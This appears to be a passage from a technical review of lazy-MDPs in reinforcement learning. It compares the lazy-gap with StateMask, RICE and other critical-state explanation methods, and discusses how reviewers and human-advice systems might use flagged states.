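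The improvement was larger when Jacq and colleagues picked the best penalty for each game separately, and the lazy agents then did significantly better than DQN trained from scratch. This comparison probably overstates the benefit. If scores vary from run to run, the best of several settings will tend to beat a single setting even when the penalty makes no difference, and the DQN baseline had no equivalent choice. It would be fairer to choose the penalty for each game on one set of runs and measure the score on new ones. They call the result promising and do not say how many seeds they used for this experiment.

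Jacq and colleagues plot how often the lazy agent took control in each of the 60 games but give no overall figure, so it is hard to tell whether these agents overrode a few of the default policy's decisions or most of them.

### Versions, code and replication

Jacq and colleagues added the experiment with half-trained agents to the 14-page preprint, along with learning curves for all 60 games. Ferret also includes the experiment in his thesis, but the nine-page version in the AAMAS proceedings omits it. The proceedings version refers to appendices that are not attached to it, so readers need the preprint or the thesis for the proofs and the tests of η_min and η_max.

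Jacq and colleagues describe the Atari results slightly differently in the proceedings and preprint abstracts. In the proceedings, they write that agents get close to DQN's performance and sometimes outperform it, even with a random default policy. In the preprint, they mention both random and pretrained defaults and call the performance "competitive", without naming DQN.

Neither version links to code for the lazy-MDP experiments. In his thesis, Ferret mentions releasing code for another project but not for this one. Other researchers could rebuild much of the set-up, since Dopamine is public and a lazy-MDP requires few changes to it, but no one seems to have published a replication of the Atari scores.

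*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) later applied a similar idea to agents that are already trained. It keeps the agent fixed and trains a second network to decide at each step whether to replace the agent's action with a random one. The network learns to randomise actions at many steps while keeping the agent's total reward as close as possible to the original. The steps where it leaves the agent's action unchanged are the critical ones. In the paper's Pong example, random moves are harmless while the ball is travelling towards the opponent but likely to lose the point when the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle. This is much like what the lazy agent learned in Breakout.

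*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) simplified the training by giving the second network a fixed bonus for every step it randomises. If all episodes have the same length, a bonus for deferring has the same effect as an equal penalty for taking control. The problem is then almost a lazy-MDP with a random default, except that the only alternative to a random action is the trained agent's own choice. The second network learns when the trained agent should act, while the single agent in Jacq and colleagues' Atari experiments had to learn when and how to act at the same time.

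## What the agent's decisions tell a person checking the policy

Jacq and colleagues hope that people will find lazy policies easier to interpret, because the agent should take control in only a handful of states. They say an expert can check those states, and the actions chosen there, against knowledge of the task. People can also compare the lazy policy's performance with the default's to see whether the gain justifies the overhead. In the earlier two-state example, the lazy policy earns 0.45 more than the default and incurs only 0.18 in penalties.

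Jacq, Ferret, Pietquin and Geist say that the method doesn't explain why the agent behaves as it does or why an action is important. Someone watching the Breakout agent can see that it takes control just before the ball reaches the paddle, but has to infer the reason from their own knowledge of the game. The agent would take control in the same frames if it were reacting to something else on the screen that changes at the same moment.

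*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the word "explanation" more loosely than Jacq and colleagues do. It places lazy-MDPs among state-level explanation methods, which look for the states that most affect an agent's performance. Jacq and colleagues say that a lazy-MDP can point to such states, but that the observer has to do the explaining.

### How a reviewer could use the method

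The two reasons Jacq and colleagues give suggest a review procedure, though they don't set one out themselves. A reviewer would choose a default policy they already understand, train a lazy agent on top of it, and list the states where the agent takes control. An expert would then go through the list. If the agent takes control where the expert sees nothing to decide, it may have found a loophole in the rewards, or its Q-values may be wrong. If it defers to the default where the expert sees danger, the reviewer would need to check whether the default already handles the situation.

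This could save the reviewer a lot of work. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the agent takes control in 10 percent of them, the reviewer has 100 decisions to examine instead of 1,000. But the default chooses the other 900 actions, and they are still part of the policy's behavior. With a random default, a robot running the converted policy would act at random most of the time, which few people would accept outside a game. A competent default avoids this problem, but the reviewer learns less about the task from the agent's decisions.

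### Three measures of importance

Jacq and colleagues compare the lazy-gap with two older measures of how much a decision matters. The action-gap is the Q-value of the best action minus that of the second-best. Importance advice, which Torrey and Taylor introduced in 2013 for agents that advise other agents, is the Q-value of the best action minus that of the worst. Highlighting critical states in this way is still a common approach to explaining agents, according to *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025).

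Suppose a state has four actions and the default picks among them uniformly at random. The three measures can then give quite different results:

| Q-values of the four actions | Action-gap | Importance advice | Lazy-gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.075 |

When only one action fails, the action-gap is zero because the two best actions tie, even though a random move would fail a quarter of the time. Importance advice is the same whether one action fails or three do. The lazy-gap distinguishes one failing action from three because it depends on how often the default policy would pick a bad action.

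Jacq and colleagues mapped all three measures on Key-Door-Treasure. The action-gap highlighted every state along the best route about equally. Importance advice mostly reflected how close the agent was to the reward and did not single out any crucial actions. The lazy-gap highlighted only the states where the agent picks up the key, goes through a door or reaches the treasure.

Averaging over the default's choices probably explains only part of this contrast. An ordinary agent that steps the wrong way can step back, so it loses two steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, this reduces its expected return by about 2 percent, whether it is at a doorway or in the middle of a room. The lazy-gap uses Q-values from the lazy-MDP, where a wrong step at a doorway can lead to long random wandering. Applied to an ordinary agent's Q-values, the lazy-gap formula might highlight much the same states as importance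 advice.

The comparison supports using the lazy-gap to find bottlenecks in a small grid, but it doesn't show which measure would work best in a game like Ms Pacman.

### When an unflagged state still matters

A decision can be important even if the agent never takes control there, for at least two reasons.

Suppose a car can go straight, which is worth 1, or swerve, which causes a crash and is worth 0. If the default always goes straight, the average Q-value of its actions is also 1. The lazy-gap is then 0, and the agent defers whatever the penalty. A mistake here would be fatal, and both the action-gap and importance advice would be 1. But a reviewer who looked only at flagged states would never see this state, and so would not know it was dangerous if someone later replaced the default with a less reliable one.

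Small losses can also add up. Suppose an agent passes through ten states, and in each one the best action is worth 0.05 more than the default's average. With a penalty of 0.06, the agent defers in all ten. Ignoring discounting, this is the right choice in the lazy-MDP, because taking control every time would gain 0.5 in reward but incur 0.6 in penalties. But the policy gives up 0.5 of the original reward, and no state is flagged. With a penalty of 0.04, all ten would be flagged, so a reviewer could guard against this by training agents with several penalties.

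Jacq and colleagues have a reply to the first example, because they define importance relative to the default. But they argue that two particular defaults do give information about the task as a whole:

- With a uniformly random default, the states where the agent defers are likely to be unimportant, because acting randomly is good enough there.
- With a default that mixes the optimal policy with a random one, the states where the agent takes control are likely to be important, because acting almost optimally is not good enough there.

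In the car example, a random default swerves half the time, so the lazy-gap is 0.5. A mixed default that is optimal 90 percent of the time and random otherwise swerves only 5 percent of the time, so the lazy-gap is 0.05. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent would take control under the random default but not under the mixed one. If the crash were worth −100 instead of 0, the lazy-gap under the mixed default would be 5.05, and the agent would take control under that default too. A mixed default therefore helps identify states where even rare mistakes do serious harm, but building one requires the optimal policy, which a reviewer rarely has.

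Neither default solves the problem of the ten small losses, since Jacq and colleagues assume "the right penalty" in both cases.

### Explaining an agent that already exists

Training in a lazy-MDP produces a new agent, so the flagged states don't explain an agent that is already in use. Two agents can reach similar scores with different strategies, and the decisions that matter for one may not matter for the other. A reviewer could instead use the existing agent as the default policy. The flagged states would then suggest where the existing agent makes mistakes, but only mistakes that the new agent has learned to correct.

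StateMask avoids this problem because it keeps the existing agent fixed and learns only when to randomise its actions. Cheng and colleagues need only the agent's observations and chosen actions, not its network or Q-values. StateMask should also catch the danger in the car example, because it replaces the agent's action with a different one, which here can only be a swerve, and the reward would fall sharply. Across ten games, randomising the steps labelled unimportant changed the average reward by about 5 percent, though the change was 15 percent in the card game DouDizhu.

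Cheng and colleagues argue that value functions don't always reflect how much a state matters to the final reward. Developers train value functions to help a policy learn, and these functions tend to give similar values to consecutive states, which makes the critical steps hard to identify. To test this, the researchers compared StateMask with three other methods, including the lazy-gap.

Each method ranked the steps in 500 recorded games per agent. The researchers took the top 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent of steps and found the longest unbroken run among them. They replayed the game up to that point, replaced the agent's actions during the run with random ones, and let the agent finish the game. A method gets a high fidelity score if randomising a short run changes the reward a lot. StateMask had the highest score in all ten games.

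In a related test, they attacked each agent at 10 percent of its steps, using each method to choose which ones. In Pong, the agent's win rate fell by 85 percentage points when StateMask chose the steps and by 36 when the lazy-gap did. In Kick-And-Defend, a simulated penalty shootout, it fell by about 28 points with either method.

These results are good evidence that StateMask is better at finding the critical steps of an existing agent. They are weaker evidence about lazy-MDPs, because Cheng and colleagues calculated the lazy-gap from the existing agents' Q-values and did not train any lazy agents. If the penalty makes the lazy-gap selective on Key-Door-Treasure, their version left out much of what makes the lazy-gap work. The fidelity test also suits StateMask, which learns by randomising actions and so trains on nearly the same quantity the test measures. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge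 that StateMask may miss important states whose good and bad effects on the reward cancel out.

The simpler training in *RICE* took 16.8 percent less time on average than StateMask's, with comparable fidelity. Cheng and colleagues then improved agents by restarting their training from a mixture of critical states and the usual starting points. In a simulated driving task, the agent's average reward rose from 10.3 to 17.0, compared with 11.7 when the restart states were random. For a simulated hopping robot, the choice of states made little difference (3,664 with critical states, 3,649 with random ones). At least in some tasks, critical states can therefore be used to improve an agent as well as being shown to people.

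RICE's fixed bonus gives it the same difficulty with small losses as a lazy-MDP. A bonus of 0.06 would outweigh a loss of 0.05 in each of the ten states. Cheng and colleagues also note that an agent may already have learned the best action in a critical state, in which case more training there won't help much. This matters to a reviewer too, because a state is critical if a mistake there would lose a lot of reward, whether or not the agent makes one.

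Levin and Chockler (2024), in *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, look for groups of states instead of single ones. They suspect that in a complex task a single decision rarely matters much, but several often matter together. In randomly chosen states, they replace a trained policy's action with a default, which is to repeat the previous action. They record the reward over many runs and use a statistical method to find groups of states that matter jointly. This could help with the ten small losses, because restoring the policy's choices in the whole group would recover the full 0.5.

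To test the groups, Levin and Chockler start with a policy that only repeats its last action and restore the original decisions one group at a time. In the Atari game Krull, one version of their method recovered the reward with fewer of the original decisions than any earlier ranking did. In Bowling, one version reached 80 percent of the original reward sooner than a simple ranking by how often each state occurs, but the simple ranking reached 95 percent first. In many other Atari games, their method beat one of its two main competitors but not the other. They recommend trying several methods on each policy.

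*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) groups lazy-MDPs with StateMask and RICE, and objects that they all depend on a sufficiently developed policy, which limits their use while an agent is still learning. This seems right for lazy-MDPs, because an agent with poor Q-values will take control in the wrong places. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and finds no consensus on how to classify them. It covers many approaches besides showing critical states, including decision trees, programs and other policies that people can read directly.

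### Deciding when to advise a person

The default policy can also represent a person, while a machine decides when to offer advice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, cite lazy-MDPs as a model with a similar option to defer. Their machine either recommends an action or leaves the person alone, and it incurs a penalty β each time it gives advice. Unlike a lazy agent, it can't impose its choice. The person follows a recommendation with some probability (the adherence level) and otherwise takes one of the other actions.

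In the fork from earlier, going right earns 1, going left earns 0, and the person picks at random without advice. The penalty β is 0.3. If the person follows advice 90 percent of the time, recommending "right" raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.4, so the machine should give advice. If the person follows advice only 70 percent of the time, the gain is 0.2, which is less than the penalty, so the machine should stay silent. The machine may therefore stay silent even when a decision is important, because the person doesn't follow advice often enough.

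Chen and colleagues prove that whenever the best policy gives advice, advising now and continuing optimally is worth at least β more than leaving the person alone until the end. This condition is looser than the lazy-gap rule, which compares taking control with deferring for one step. Part of the gain may come from later advice, so the result doesn't show that advice in the current state is worth β.

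One of their algorithms first explores the task and the person's responses, and can then compute near-optimal advice for any value of β without collecting more data. A user could therefore compare several penalties, or limit the number of recommendations instead. This would make it easier to notice small losses that the user would miss with a single penalty.

They tested the approach on a version of the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird crosses a grid, collects stars and avoids walls. The first part of the map has mostly stars, the second mostly walls, and the third both. One simulated player always went for stars, and another focused on avoiding walls. With β set to 0.3, the machine advised the star collector almost only in the second and third parts, and the cautious player almost only in the first and third. Both players had the same map, so the difference came from what each did badly.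 This illustrates Jacq and colleagues' point that a state's importance depends on the default policy. But the players followed fixed rules and had fixed adherence levels, unlike most real people.

### Whether people judge agents better

Jacq and colleagues did not run a user study. The closest test of the idea on people was a study of StateMask by Cheng and colleagues, which included the lazy-gap. They showed 41 participants videos of Kick-And-Defend that highlighted the steps each method identified as critical, and asked which explanation best matched their intuition. Most chose StateMask, 71 percent for a near-optimal agent and 59 percent for a weaker one.

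The study measured what people prefer, not whether they can predict what an agent will do or find its mistakes. Their preferences may even conflict with those goals, because a reviewer most needs help where an agent behaves unexpectedly. The study also used the lazy-gap of existing agents, so no participant saw an agent trained in a lazy-MDP.

Two other projects gave people tasks closer to a reviewer's work, though neither tested lazy-MDPs. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), thirteen graduate students tried to identify the event that made a simulated driving agent change its behaviour. Eight used an interactive system called ASQ-IT, and five used HIGHLIGHTS, which summarises an agent's behaviour in selected clips. With groups this small, the study could detect only a very large difference between the two tools.

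*xSRL* (2024) showed participants how an agent behaved in the states with the highest estimated risk, and asked them why the agent had chosen an action and whether it would reach its goal safely. One could ask people the same questions about a lazy agent after showing them the states where it takes control. A control group would need to see randomly chosen moments from the same episodes, because watching any part of an agent's behaviour may help people predict the rest.
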